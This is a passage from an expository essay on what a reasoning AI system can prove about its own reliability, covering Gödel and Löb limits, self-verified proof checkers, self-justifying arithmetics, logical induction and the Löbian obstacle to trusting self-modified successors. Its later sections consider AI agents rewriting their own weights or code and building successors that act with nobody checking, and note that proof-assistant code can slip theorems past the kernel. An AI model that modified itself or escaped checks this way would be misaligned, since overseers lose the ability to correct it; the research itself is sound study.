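The argument applies only if the A that gives the verdict is the same program as the A that Gödel_program runs, and both receive the same input. A model that reads the program during a long conversation, with other instructions in its context, may answer differently from the version the program calls. It can then truthfully say that the program is well-behaved, because the called version will abstain. Panigrahy and Sharan discuss improving A in this way, and note that we can always write a new Gödel_program for the improved system.

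### How strict the definitions are

One odd consequence of the definition of human-level reasoning is that a system can stop meeting it without any change to its program. Suppose a system is accurate but nobody trusts it, so nobody can prove that Gödel_program is well-behaved. If people later start to trust the system, they can prove it, and the system no longer counts as a human-level reasoner.

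The people's proof also assumes that A is accurate, a premise A can't safely use. Lucas likewise relied on his opponent's assurance that the machine was consistent. If people trust A because it has passed a million tests, they have strong evidence that Gödel_program halts, but not a proof in the usual sense. Panigrahy and Sharan allow trust to rest on testing, and their theorem then assumes that A is accurate.

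A similar trick works against people. Suppose a program shows its own text to a particular mathematician, waits for her answer, and loops for ever if and only if she calls it well-behaved. If she always answers eventually and never makes a mistake, the program is well-behaved. Her colleagues can prove this if they trust her, but she can't correctly say so in her answer to the program. By the same definition she would not be a human-level reasoner, though this would hardly be a reason to doubt her mathematical ability. Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that human reasoning is superior to AI, and they distinguish their result from the arguments of Lucas and Penrose.

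Accuracy is the most demanding of the three definitions. Like factivity, it allows no mistakes, so the theorem does not apply to a model that is nearly always right. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that an accurate and trusted system might solve a vast number of interesting problems, since their proof only identifies particular problems it cannot solve.

The result matters for an AI system that approves other programs, such as a code reviewer whose approval a company treats as final. The programs under review may well call the reviewer, and Panigrahy and Sharan note that such self-referential calls become more plausible as systems become more general. A reviewer that must never approve a faulty program has to reject some good ones or abstain on them, and it cannot use its record of never being wrong as a reason to approve them.

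## What a system can still verify about its own reasoning

An AI code reviewer that cannot prove all its approvals correct can still prove more limited claims about its reasoning. It can restrict a claim to short proofs or to a few of its axioms, assume an extra axiom, or reason by different rules. Each option has a drawback, and often the resulting proof would not persuade anyone who already doubted the system's reasoning.

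### Ruling out short contradictions

For a formal system T and a number n, let Con_T(n) be the statement that no proof in T of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. If T is consistent, it can prove Con_T(n) by checking every text of at most n symbols. But with an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ texts of 100 symbols, so nobody could write this proof out even for n = 100.

In 1979 the logician Harvey Friedman asked whether T has much shorter proofs of Con_T(n). Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, reviews the answer, much of which he found in the 1980s. For many systems, including PA and the usual set theory, the length of the shortest proof is at most a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. The method uses partial definitions of truth. No formula of arithmetic defines truth for all arithmetical statements, but one does for statements of limited complexity,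 and a proof of n symbols contains only such statements. T can therefore show that the axioms in such a proof are true in this limited sense, that each step preserves this truth, and that 0 = 1 is not true.

Friedman also found a lower bound, which grows as some fixed power of n. The argument adapts Gödel's:

1. Let D(n) be a sentence that is true exactly if T has no proof of D(n) with at most n symbols.
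2. If T had such a proof, it could check the proof and so refute D(n). A consistent T therefore has no such proof, which makes D(n) true, and every proof of it has more than n symbols.
3. T has a short derivation of D(n) from a statement that T has no short contradictions. A proof of that statement therefore can't be very short either, since otherwise D(n) would have a short proof.

The second incompleteness theorem follows from this bound, as *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) explains. If T proved that Con_T(n) holds for every n, it could prove each instance by substituting a number for n. The length of that proof would grow only with the number of digits in n, so for large n the proof would be shorter than the bound allows.

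For some systems, the lower and upper bounds are close. The length of the shortest proof of Con_T(n) is at least proportional to n/(log n)² and at most proportional to n. So to rule out any proof of a contradiction up to a billion symbols long, such a system has to write a very long proof, though not an absurdly long one.

A more serious problem is that an inconsistent T also proves Con_T(n). Pudlák remarks that a consistency proof is useless if it comes from a theory we don't already believe to be consistent. A sceptic would prefer a proof in some weaker system S that she accepts. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) imagines such a sceptic, Ulphia, who would be satisfied if PA had no contradiction short enough for anyone to find. Pudlák and others conjecture that when T is sufficiently stronger than S, the length of the shortest proofs of Con_T(n) in S grows faster than any polynomial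 in n. If they are right, any proof we can show Ulphia rules out only contradictions much shorter than the proof, and she may reasonably keep looking for longer ones. A proof of the conjecture would also show that P ≠ NP, a famous open problem, so we are unlikely to have one soon.

### Checking some of the axioms

PA has infinitely many axioms, because it has a separate induction axiom for each property its language can express. Any one proof uses only finitely many of them. Logicians divide PA into fragments, where fragment x allows induction only for properties up to complexity x. Every finite set of PA's axioms lies within some fragment. For each fragment, PA proves that the fragment is consistent, again using a partial definition of truth.

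A system that reasons in Peano arithmetic can finish an argument and then prove that the axioms it used do not contradict one another. But this proof uses induction for more complex properties than the argument did, so it relies on stronger assumptions than the ones it checks. It is therefore unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts the original axioms.

For each number x, PA proves that fragment x is consistent, but it cannot prove the general statement that every fragment is consistent. A contradiction in PA would use only finitely many axioms and so would lie in some fragment. The general statement therefore implies Con(PA), which PA cannot prove.

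### Proof checkers verified in their own language

Mathematicians and programmers increasingly write proofs in a proof assistant, a program in which a small core called the kernel checks every step. Two of the most widely used are Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq). In both, a statement is a type and a proof of it is a program of that type, so checking a proof means checking that a program has the stated type.

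A bug in the kernel could let a false statement through. *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq* (Sozeau, Forster and colleagues, 2024) reports that people have found an average of one critical bug a year in Coq. In the MetaCoq project, Sozeau, Forster and others have therefore written a type checker in Coq and used Coq to verify it. *Coq Coq Correct!* (Sozeau, Boulier and colleagues, 2020) proves that the checker is sound, meaning that whatever it accepts follows from Coq's typing rules. *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (Sozeau, 2021) also lists the converse, that the checker accepts everything the rules allow.

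These proofs do not establish that the rules themselves are free of contradiction. As *Martin-Löf à la Coq* (2023) notes, MetaCoq assumes normalization, meaning that evaluating any program in the theory eventually stops at a final form. The checker compares programs by evaluating them, so without normalization it might run forever. But normalization also implies consistency, because a proof of a false statement such as 0 = 1 would be a program that evaluates to a final form of that type, and no such form exists. So if Coq could prove normalization for its whole theory, it could prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. In the 1990s Bruno Barras and Benjamin Werner did prove normalization in Coq for a smaller theory, the Calculus of Constructions, where this obstacle doesn't arise.

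Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, did something similar for Lean. His checker is written in Lean and handles the whole language. It took 59 minutes to check Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, compared with 45 minutes for the official C++ kernel. He could not assume normalization, because some Lean programs are known never to stop evaluating. The checker therefore gives up with an error after 1,000 nested calls, which is enough for all of Mathlib.

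Lean cannot prove that its own rules are consistent unless they are in fact inconsistent. Carneiro had earlier proved their consistency on paper, using set theory with additional axioms about very large infinite sets. Both projects also have gaps that further work could fill. MetaCoq took as an axiom the correctness of its guard checker, which makes sure recursive definitions terminate. Carneiro's proof of correctness needs each Lean program to have essentially one type, and he had to downgrade this from a theorem to a conjecture after he found an error in his earlier proof.

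In the published version of the paper, Carneiro reports proofs that parts of the kernel are correct and says the work exposed a soundness bug, which has since been fixed. According to the abstract of a 2026 POPL talk, *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean*, nobody had yet formalized the proof that Lean's theory is sound.

In 2006, John Harrison used HOL Light, another proof assistant, which he wrote, to prove that HOL Light without its axiom of infinity is consistent. He also proved the full system consistent, but only after adding an axiom that makes the system doing the proving stronger. In both cases, the system doing the proving is stronger than the one it proves consistent, and the two can't be equal.

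### Models that submit their proofs to a checker

A developer can use an outside proof assistant to decide which of a model's statements count as asserted. According to *Construction-Verification* (2026), a benchmark for applied mathematics in Lean 4, if the proof type-checks against the statement, the theorem is true, relative to the consistency of the proof system. This holds even if the model guessed or reached the proof by muddled reasoning.

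Suppose the model also has its own weights and the source code of the checker. It could in principle prove that every statement the checker accepts follows from Lean's axioms, once someone completes the work that Carneiro began. If Lean is consistent, the model still can't prove this through the checker, for the same reason as with a checker for PA. In practice, I would expect this to be the least of a user's worries, and several more ordinary problems come first:

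- The formal statement may not say what the user meant. The kernel checks the proof against the statement and has no access to the user's intention.
- Lean lets users write programs that manipulate proofs, and Carneiro points out that "malicious (or confused)" code can use this power to add a theorem without sending it through the kernel. A model that writes the code as well as the proof could do this by accident. The remedy is to run the finished file through a separate checker.
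- The kernel may have a bug. A second checker helps if its authors wrote it independently, but Lean4Lean follows the C++ kernel closely and shares a data structure with it. Carneiro found that most of the oddities he came across were in both.

The Lean Kernel Arena addresses the last of these by running many independent checkers on the same tests, including proofs they should reject. Breitner and Hanson (2026) discussed one discrepancy it had exposed. Nanoda, a checker written in Rust, accepted "theorems" whose statements were not propositions, which the official kernel rejects. Breitner considered the case borderline because nobody could use it to prove a falsehood. Comparing checkers this way takes little effort and doesn't rely on any checker to verify itself, but it doesn't prove that any of them is correct.

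### Adding one's own consistency as an axiom

As we saw with PA, we can add to a sound system an axiom stating that its existing proofs can be trusted, and then do the same for the enlarged system. In the simplest version, T₀ is T, and each T_{k+1} is T_k plus Con(T_k). Alan Turing studied such progressions in his doctoral thesis, published in 1939, and continued them past all the finite stages. The system T_ω combines every T_k, the next one adds Con(T_ω), and so on.

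Turing proved that these progressions can reach any true statement of the form "every number has property A", where a machine can check whether a given number has A. This sounds like an escape from incompleteness, so it is worth seeing how it works. A program has to list the stages that go into the infinite one, and Turing chose the program cleverly:

1. The program lists T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. Before listing T_n, it checks whether n has property A.
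2. If it finds a number without the property, it lists a different system from then on. Let L be the combination of everything the program lists, and let L⁺ be L together with Con(L). The program now lists L⁺. It can refer to L because, like a quine, it can obtain its own code.
3. L⁺ can prove that if some number lacked property A, then L would include L⁺, and so would prove Con(L). By the second incompleteness theorem, L would be inconsistent.
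4. But Con(L) is an axiom of L⁺, so L⁺ concludes that every number has property A.

If the statement is true, the program never meets an exception, L is just T_ω, and the proof is sound. If the statement is false, L includes its own consistency statement and proves everything. So we can know that L⁺ is trustworthy only if we already know that every number has property A. The new axiom doesn't add that information, because we put that information in when we chose the program.

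In 1962 Solomon Feferman extended the result to every true statement of arithmetic by adding a reflection principle at each stage where Turing had added a consistency statement. Here too, no machine can pick out the right programs in general, since it could then list all the truths of arithmetic, which the first theorem rules out.

A system that follows a fixed rule to keep adding statements of its own consistency as axioms is still subject to Gödel's limit, as Lucas pointed out about machines that generate Gödel sentences forever. Adding these statements can also make a system with false beliefs inconsistent. For example, PA plus "not Con(PA)" becomes inconsistent as soon as it adds the first one.

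Nobody knows whether a system T can use proofs of polynomial length to rule out contradictions of up to n symbols in the larger system T plus Con(T), and Pudlák conjectures that it can't. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (Freund and Pakhomov, 2017) shows that PA can do this for a weaker axiom, called slow consistency. The axiom uses a function F that grows so fast that PA cannot prove that the calculation of F(x) always finishes, although it does. Slow consistency is the claim that fragment x of PA is consistent whenever the calculation of F(x) finishes. PA cannot prove this claim, and even with the claim as an axiom it cannot prove Con(PA). The paper also gives a new proof that Con(PA) amounts to repeating slow consistency ε₀ times, where ε₀ is the infinite ordinal that measures the strength of PA. So a system can be extended in much smaller steps than Turing's, but each step still adds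 an axiom that the system before it cannot prove.

### Willard's weaker arithmetic

As we saw earlier, a program that starts from PA and the statement "this very program never proves a contradiction" is inconsistent. The logician Dan Willard found that the same construction is consistent if the arithmetic is weak enough. He has developed these self-justifying theories since the 1990s, in papers including *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011).

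Willard's basic operations are subtraction and division instead of addition and multiplication. His theories can still express "x times y is z" using division, but they do not prove that every two numbers have a product. This blocks the proof of the second theorem. That proof needs the principle that if T proves A, then T proves that it proves A. The second of these proofs is longer, so the number that encodes it is much larger. A theory can't carry out this step if it can't prove that large enough numbers exist.

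The theories are stronger than this may suggest. Willard can add suitable translations of every statement of the form "every number has property A" that PA proves, and the theory still proves its own consistency. However, it cannot prove the elementary fact that any two numbers have a product.

If a theory of this kind accepts that any two numbers have a sum, it can prove only that no *cut-free* proof, meaning a proof without lemmas, leads to a contradiction in it. Every proof with lemmas has a cut-free counterpart, but the increase in length can exceed any fixed tower of exponentials, and a theory with so little arithmetic cannot prove that texts of that length exist. To cover proofs with lemmas as well, Willard has to drop the assumption that any two numbers have a sum.

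The theory's proof of its own consistency also seems to be little evidence that it is consistent, because the proof relies on an axiom that asserts this, and an inconsistent theory could have the same axiom. The real evidence is Willard's own proof, in stronger mathematics, that the axiom does not make the theory inconsistent. He does show that a reasoner can coherently be confident of its own consistency, provided that it is sufficiently unsure about large numbers. An AI system that has to do ordinary mathematics could not meet this condition.

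### Artemov's case-by-case consistency

The logician Sergei Artemov argues that PA does prove its own consistency, and that Con(PA) is the wrong way to state that consistency. Con(PA) is a single formula about all numbers, and PA's axioms allow interpretations with additional, infinitely large "numbers". Under such an interpretation, the formula also covers "proofs" of infinite length. Consistency in the ordinary sense concerns only finite proofs, so Artemov treats it as a series of claims, one for each derivation d, that d does not end in a contradiction.

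He says that one can prove a series of claims by giving a procedure that turns each d into a proof of the corresponding claim, together with a proof in PA that the procedure always works. His procedure determines how complex the statements in d are, takes the partial definition of truth for that complexity, and shows that every line of d is true, so the last line is not 0 = 1. PA can prove that this procedure always works.

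This standard for proving infinitely many claims seems too easy to meet, although it is a reasonable one and mathematicians often prove a schema in this way. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, repeats Feferman's argument that any system S which includes PA proves that, for each number g, S proves that g is not the number of a proof of 0 = 1. If g is not the number of such a proof, a calculation shows this. If it is, S is inconsistent and proves anything, including that g is not the number of such a proof. Because of this second case, the argument gives no reassurance that S is consistent. It also works for PA plus "not Con(PA)", and even for an inconsistent system.

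Artemov's procedure does not use this trick, and his reasoning about truth is informative to anyone who already accepts PA. But if a system reports only that it has a verified procedure of this type, we learn very little. To get from "I can prove each case" to "every case is true", the system needs the reflection principle, which, by Löb's theorem, it cannot prove. Artemov's result adds little for an AI system that has just written a particular proof, since the system could already read the proof's last line.

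### Weaver's assertible statements

Weaver was interested in the gap between "I can prove each case" and "every case is true" because it could stop a machine from acting. Suppose a machine M reasons in S and may take a certain action only after proving A. M builds an assistant to search for proofs in S, and the assistant reports finding a proof of A. M can then conclude that S proves A, but by Löb's theorem it can't in general conclude A from this, so it has to go through the whole proof itself. In another of Weaver's cases, M has a short proof that a proof of A exists, but the proof of A is too long to write out.

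Letting M act on "A is provable" as well as on A could solve both problems, but M might prove only "either A is true or A is provable", which this rule doesn't cover. M might also prove that each instance of a general claim is provable without being able to prove the claim. Deleting every mention of provability doesn't work either. PA proves "if PA proves Con(PA), then PA proves 0 = 1", and deleting "PA proves" leaves "if Con(PA), then 0 = 1", which is false if PA is consistent.

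Weaver's solution is a predicate, □, which means that a statement is assertible, or has a conclusive justification. Earlier, □ meant provability in T. If A holds, then □A holds, and □ combines with "and", "or", "if" and "for all" in the expected way. Weaver omits the reverse principle, that □A implies A, because adopting it would mean accepting all justifications as sound, including any that rely on the principle itself. Weaver also uses intuitionistic logic, in which we may not assume that a statement about assertibility is either true or false.

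He adds one more axiom, that all the other axioms are assertible. The system can then prove that all its theorems are assertible, because its axioms are assertible and its rules of inference preserve assertibility. It can also prove that its own consistency is assertible. M now follows the rule that □A permits whatever A permits, which gives the right result in all the cases above. For example, if A is true or provable, then A is assertible.

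To see why this doesn't lead to a contradiction, take a sentence L that is true exactly if L is not assertible. If L were true, it would be assertible, and therefore false. So L is false. If we could infer L from □L (L is assertible), then the falsity of L would imply that L is not assertible. That is equivalent to L, so we would have a contradiction. Without the inference from □L to L, this contradiction doesn't follow.

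Weaver proves that if S is sound, his system never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible. Consistency of S is not enough. If we start from PA plus "not Con(PA)", the system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible, and M could then do anything that a proof of 0 = 1 permits.

I think the main objection is that the system's statement about itself has very little content. All the axioms for □ remain true if □ applies to every sentence, as Weaver notes in a remark about consistency, so "All my theorems are assertible" doesn't exclude anything. M can safely act on □A because of Weaver's theorem about sound systems, but M can't prove that theorem about its own system, because it would imply that the system is consistent. M's designers would be relying on their own belief that S is sound. That may be reasonable, but then M's ability to prove its own "soundness" doesn't justify the design.

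### Giving up one of Löb's conditions

The derivation of Löb's theorem uses the principle that if a reasoner believes something, it also believes that it believes it. Ahrenbach proposes two logics of knowledge and belief that leave this principle out. The stronger one instead requires that an agent who believes A does not also believe that it doesn't know A. The agent still never believes a contradiction, and whatever it knows is true. To show that Löb's theorem no longer follows, Ahrenbach describes a situation in which the agent believes "if I believe p, then p" but does not believe p.

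It is quite plausible that a person could believe something without believing that they believe it, since people often fail to notice what they believe. This is less plausible for a system that has its own code. If believing A means that a certain program prints A, the system can run the program, confirm that it prints A and conclude that it believes A. A formal system with enough arithmetic satisfies the principle that if it believes A, it believes that it believes A, whether or not its designers want it to.

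Ahrenbach's treatment of knowledge also has a flaw. He keeps both the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true and the rule that the agent knows every theorem. Once self-referential sentences are allowed, these two are enough to produce Montague's version of the knower paradox, even if the agent does not always know what it knows. Ahrenbach's models show that his logics are consistent without such sentences, but so were the logics he set out to replace. His change may help with belief, but for knowledge we still have to give up something else, as Alexander and Pedersen did.

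### Degrees of belief

These systems either assert a statement or do not. A system that assigns probabilities is less restricted, because it can be slightly wrong about itself. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two colleagues looked for a way to assign a probability to every sentence of a language that can also talk about those probabilities. They wanted the assignment to satisfy a reflection principle: if the probability of A lies strictly between a and b, then the system assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does.

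They proved that for any consistent theory there is an assignment that satisfies this principle and obeys the usual laws of probability. Consider a sentence G that is true exactly if its probability is less than 1. If the probability of G were less than 1, the system would be certain of this and therefore certain of G, so the probability would be 1, a contradiction. The probability of G is therefore 1. The system is then also certain that the probability of G is less than 1, which is false. But for any margin, it is certain that the probability is within that margin of 1. The system knows its own probabilities to any desired precision, but not exactly, and this small error avoids the paradox.

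The result has three limits. The proof shows only that such an assignment exists, and no program can compute one. The system also can't be certain that it satisfies the principle and the laws of probability. It is certain that the probability of G is less than 1, so if it applied the principle to that statement, it would conclude, as we did, that the probability is 1. Finally, the principle doesn't ensure that the probabilities are any good. A system that starts from PA plus "not Con(PA)" can know its own probabilities very accurately and still be certain that PA is inconsistent, which is false.

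Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a computable method of assigning probabilities to logical sentences by treating the probabilities as market prices. A share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true, and its price is the sentence's probability. Each day, a separate program lists more theorems of some theory T. The traders are all the strategies that a reasonably fast program could follow. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses do not. The algorithm simulates more and more of these traders, pools their orders, and sets each day's prices so that the pool can gain almost nothing, so no trader exploits the market.

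Several facts about self-knowledge follow from this condition. For any computable function f, even one that grows enormously fast, the price on day n of the statement "T has no contradiction of up to f(n) symbols" approaches 1. The system therefore becomes confident that T has no contradictions of lengths far beyond any it could have checked. If T can neither prove nor refute Con(T), the price of Con(T) settles strictly between 0 and 1. The price of the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" settles close to 50 cents.

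It also comes to trust its own later opinions. Roughly, on the supposition that a statement's price will be above 90 cents at some later date, the system now values the statement at about 90 cents or more. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because the system claims only that its later beliefs are, on the whole, at least as well founded as their prices imply, not that a statement is true if it believes it.

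These guarantees hold only in the limit. They do not bound how many days a price takes to become reasonable, or how far off it is today, and a system would need a bound on today's error to decide now whether to rely on its own reasoning. The algorithm is also far too slow to run on any interesting problem, and it inherits whatever is wrong with T, since it ends up certain of everything that T proves. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) still lists the problem of combining logic with probability as open, three years after Garrabrant published the best solution so far.

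## Trusting a modified copy or a successor

A system that can read its weights file may also be able to write to it. It could change some of its parameters, train a new version of itself, or write a different program to take over its work. It then has to judge a system that will keep making decisions after the change, perhaps with nobody checking them. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found that an agent that acts only on proofs has trouble approving even an exact copy of itself.

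### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose an agent A controls the gates of a dam, and its goal is that the valley below never floods. The agent takes an action only after proving in a formal system T that the action is safe, meaning that the valley will not flood if anyone takes it. Now suppose A considers building a successor, B, which runs on a faster computer and follows the same rule. Building B is an action, so A must first prove that building B is safe.

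Write Safe(b) for "action b is safe" and □ for "T proves". A's reasoning runs as follows:

1. A reads B's program and proves that, for every action b, if B takes b, then □Safe(b).
2. To approve B, A has to prove that, for every action b, if B takes b, then Safe(b).
3. The missing link is □Safe(b) → Safe(b), for every action b that B might take. These are instances of T's reflection principle.
4. By Löb's theorem, a consistent T proves such an instance only if it already proves Safe(b).

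A can therefore approve B only by checking B's possible actions one at a time or by working out in advance which actions B will take, and either way A does the work that B was meant to take over.

For example, suppose T proves that opening every gate during a storm is not safe. Unless something else in B's program stops B from opening them all, A has to prove that T does not also have a proof that this is safe, which amounts to proving Con(T).

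A has the same difficulty trusting an unmodified copy of itself, so the difficulty doesn't depend on B being faster or cleverer. It also applies to A's own decisions tomorrow, if A needs a proof before leaving itself switched on.

The problem would be easy if A could predict everything B will do. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require that an agent be able to approve a successor without knowing its specific actions. They call this the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares describe the aim as reasoning reliably about future versions of an agent that may be far more intelligent than the current one.

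The designers could give A permission to build any agent that acts only on proofs in T and holds its own successors to the same restriction. If T is sound, this never leads to harm, and A doesn't have to prove anything about T. But A then relies on the designers' judgment that T is sound, and the permission covers only the kinds of successor they foresaw, so A could not use it to judge one that reasons from new axioms.

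### Successors with weaker logic

A can approve B if B reasons in a weaker system. Let T₀ be PA, and let each T_{k+1} be T_k plus the axiom "for every x, if T_k proves P(x), then P(x)" for each property P. An agent that reasons in T₅ can then approve a successor that reasons in T₄, which can approve one in T₃, and so on down to T₀. An agent that reasons in T₀ cannot approve any successor that uses all of PA.

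Starting with a stronger theory makes the chain of successors longer, but the chain still ends. If the first agent reasons in the combination of all the T_k, it has to choose a particular k for its successor, and each later successor must use a smaller k. Continuing the sequence of theories past the finite stages doesn't allow an endless chain either, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. For the same reason, there are no endless chains among Alexander's machines.

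Each generation also loses the ability to prove some theorems. A Goodstein sequence, for example, starts from a whole number and follows a fixed rule that usually makes it grow enormously before it falls to zero. For each starting number, PA can prove that the sequence reaches zero, but it cannot prove that all of them do. T₁ can prove this, so the successor can prove less than the agent that built it, even though it was meant to be an improvement.

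Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for an endless sequence of agents whose logic doesn't weaken from one to the next. Suppose systems S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on all extend PA, and each has axioms stating that the next one's proofs are correct. S₀ is then inconsistent, even though no system has axioms about its own proofs. The systems differ only in their numbering, and S₀ can prove that any proof in S₀ becomes a proof in S₁ if we add 1 to every index. S₀ therefore proves that S₁ proves whatever S₀ does. Since S₀ also proves that S₁'s proofs are correct, it proves that its own are correct, and by Löb's theorem it is inconsistent.

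One of their repairs adds a condition to the axioms. S_n accepts the proofs of S_{n+1} *if n is not the number of a proof of a contradiction in ZF*, the usual set theory. If ZF is consistent, every n meets this condition, and S_n can confirm by calculation that its own n does, so each agent can approve a successor whose logic is equally strong. But S₀ cannot prove that every n meets the condition, since that would mean proving ZF consistent, so it can no longer shift its own proofs up to S₁.

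The drawback is that S₀ proves that ZF is inconsistent. It can still prove that if every n met the condition, S₀ would be inconsistent. From this, by an argument like Löb's, it proves that some n fails the condition, that is, that ZF is inconsistent. If ZF is consistent, S₀ is consistent but unsound, like PA plus "not Con(PA)".

Their other repair uses a single system for all the agents, with a symbol k for some whole number whose value the system cannot determine. Its special axioms state that if k is greater than 0 and the system proves P, then P is true with k − 1 in place of k. In the dam example, the agents would prove that the valley stays dry for the next k steps. When B proves that an action is safe for k steps, A can conclude that it is safe for k − 1 steps.

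These axioms are true whatever number k stands for. They are trivially true when k is 0. If they are true when k is n, then everything the system proves is true when k is n, and this makes the axioms true when k is n + 1. The symbol k works like a countdown whose value the agents don't know. The designers know that it could start from any number, so the agents can be safe for any finite number of steps. It is less clear what an actual agent using k would believe. Both repairs are better seen as proofs that the obstacle is not absolute than as designs for an AI system.

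### The procrastination paradox

No endless sequence of this kind avoids false beliefs like the one about ZF. Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that if every theory in an endless series extends PA and proves the next one sound, then the theories have only nonstandard models, which are interpretations with infinitely large "numbers". Each theory therefore proves something false about the ordinary whole numbers.

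The name comes from a story about a button. There is one agent for each day, for ever, and the goal is that somebody presses the button on some day, no matter which. Each agent follows the rule "if I can prove that a later agent will press the button, I leave it alone; otherwise I press it". Today's agent reasons:

1. Tomorrow's agent will either press the button or prove that a later agent will.
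2. Whatever tomorrow's agent proves is true, so somebody will press the button tomorrow or later.
3. There is no need to press it today.

Every agent can reason in the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. Each agent has proved the false statement "somebody will press the button later" but never sees evidence against it, because there is always another day. In a nonstandard model, somebody presses the button on an infinitely distant day.

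*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, a post on the Alignment Forum, traces the flaw to the endless sequence in which each agent's system treats the next as sound, and shows that the paradox does not depend on proofs. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about the probable output of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. It avoids contradictions because it may give either answer in borderline cases. Suppose each agent presses the button unless the oracle reports that the probability of a later press is above zero. If nobody ever presses, that probability is exactly zero, which is a borderline case. The oracle may therefore report "above zero" every day, and then nobody presses.

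A deadline removes the paradox, because the last agent cannot prove that a later one will press the button and so presses it itself. Any earlier agents who left the job to others were then right to do so. A goal that loses value with each day of delay probably helps too.

Goals of avoidance are also less vulnerable to errors in A's theory. "The valley never floods" is false only if the valley floods on some particular day. If A's theory describes the dam as a process that a computer can simulate, the theory can prove by calculation that such a flood happens. A consistent theory therefore never proves that the valley stays dry forever when it will in fact flood, even if the theory is unsound in other ways. But a consistent theory can prove "somebody will press the button one day" when nobody ever will, because no single day without a press refutes the claim.

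### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

The best-known design for a self-modifying system that relies on proof, the Gödel machine, predates this work. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed it in 2003 in *Gödel Machines*. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving method, which may be poor, and a proof searcher, which systematically tries out programs that print proofs. When the searcher finds a proof that a particular rewrite of the machine's software would increase the machine's expected utility, the machine carries out the rewrite. A rewrite can change any part of the software, and according to *2006* (2007), a survey of the history of AI, it may even destroy the proof searcher.

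The machine must prove that switching to the new software now is worth more than keeping the old software and continuing to search, which may find a better rewrite. Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem follows from this requirement. As he explains in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), the machine can't get stuck at a local maximum, where every small change makes things worse but a large one would help, because it has already proved that looking for alternatives isn't useful.

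The theorem's guarantee is only as reliable as the initial axioms, which describe the hardware, the original software, whatever the designers know about the environment, and a formal goal. The machine does not have to prove any of these axioms. If the hardware axioms omit a faulty memory chip, or the goal omits something the designers cared about, the machine may prove that a disastrous rewrite is useful. If the axioms are inconsistent, it can prove that every rewrite is useful.

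Since the axioms describe the machine's own software, the machine has its code from the start, and the Löbian obstacle seems to apply to it. Suppose it considers replacing its proof searcher with a faster one that uses the same axioms. The value of the switch depends on the rewrites the new searcher will make later. The machine can prove that the new searcher will make only rewrites that can be proved useful from the axioms, but it can't prove in general that these rewrites will *be* useful. The obstacle may be smaller here than for the agent at the dam, because the machine only has to compare two options. If the old searcher would eventually make the same rewrites, any doubt about the axioms affects both options equally. The comparison doesn't help when a rewrite would lead the machine to very different later rewrites.

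Schmidhuber also claims that if there is no provably useful way of rewriting the software, humans will not find one either. This would be true of humans who accepted only proofs from the machine's axioms. But engineers can adopt new axioms, and they regularly make changes because those changes work in tests.

Zhang and colleagues prove that their introspective programs, which simulate their own code, are equivalent to Gödel machines in a suitable sense. The optimality guarantee therefore applies to these programs too, and it still depends on what the system can prove.

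### Agents that compare expected value

An agent that weighs probabilities doesn't need a proof that its successor is always right. In *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), one agent trusts another, relative to a given set of possible modifications, if it does not prefer to modify the other when it has the chance. An agent's properties *tile* if the agent at earlier moments trusts itself at later moments, and so has no motive to change them. The definition also covers a human who trusts an AI system, and an AI system that is content to let humans make their own decisions.

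Updateless decision theory, or UDT, recommends the action that an agent would have wanted to commit itself to in advance. For example, a being that can perfectly predict the agent's actions tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying is a pure loss, and most decision theories advise against it. UDT advises paying, because the agent would have promised to pay if it could have done so before the toss. An agent that already acts as it would have promised to act has little reason to bind itself by rewriting its own code.

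Demski and colleagues sketch three theorems in the main text. In each, the agent does not strictly prefer to modify itself if certain assumptions hold.

One is about an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, meaning its response to every possible observation. It assumes that the world is "fair", so that the agent's payoff depends only on its outward behaviour. For example, a fair world can penalise agents for walking east, but not for being written in C++. For any policy in which the agent rewrites its code, there is another in which it only pretends to, then does whatever the rewritten version would have done. The two policies produce the same outward behaviour, so they have equal value and the rewriting gains nothing. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent makes a single decision and never has to trust a later one. No real agent could work out all its responses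 in advance.

A more realistic agent chooses only its response to the present observation and is uncertain about its other choices. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose somebody asks it to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, and asks again, telling it that this is the second time. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it believes that it probably chose red the first time, it will choose red again. This agent would have good reason to rewrite itself, so a theorem about such agents has to exclude cases like this. Demski and colleagues assume that if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own overall, then each of its actions also looks at least as good when the agent considers it separately. Given this assumption and fairness, the agent again has no strict preference for modifying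 itself. But they say that it now trusts itself because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good".

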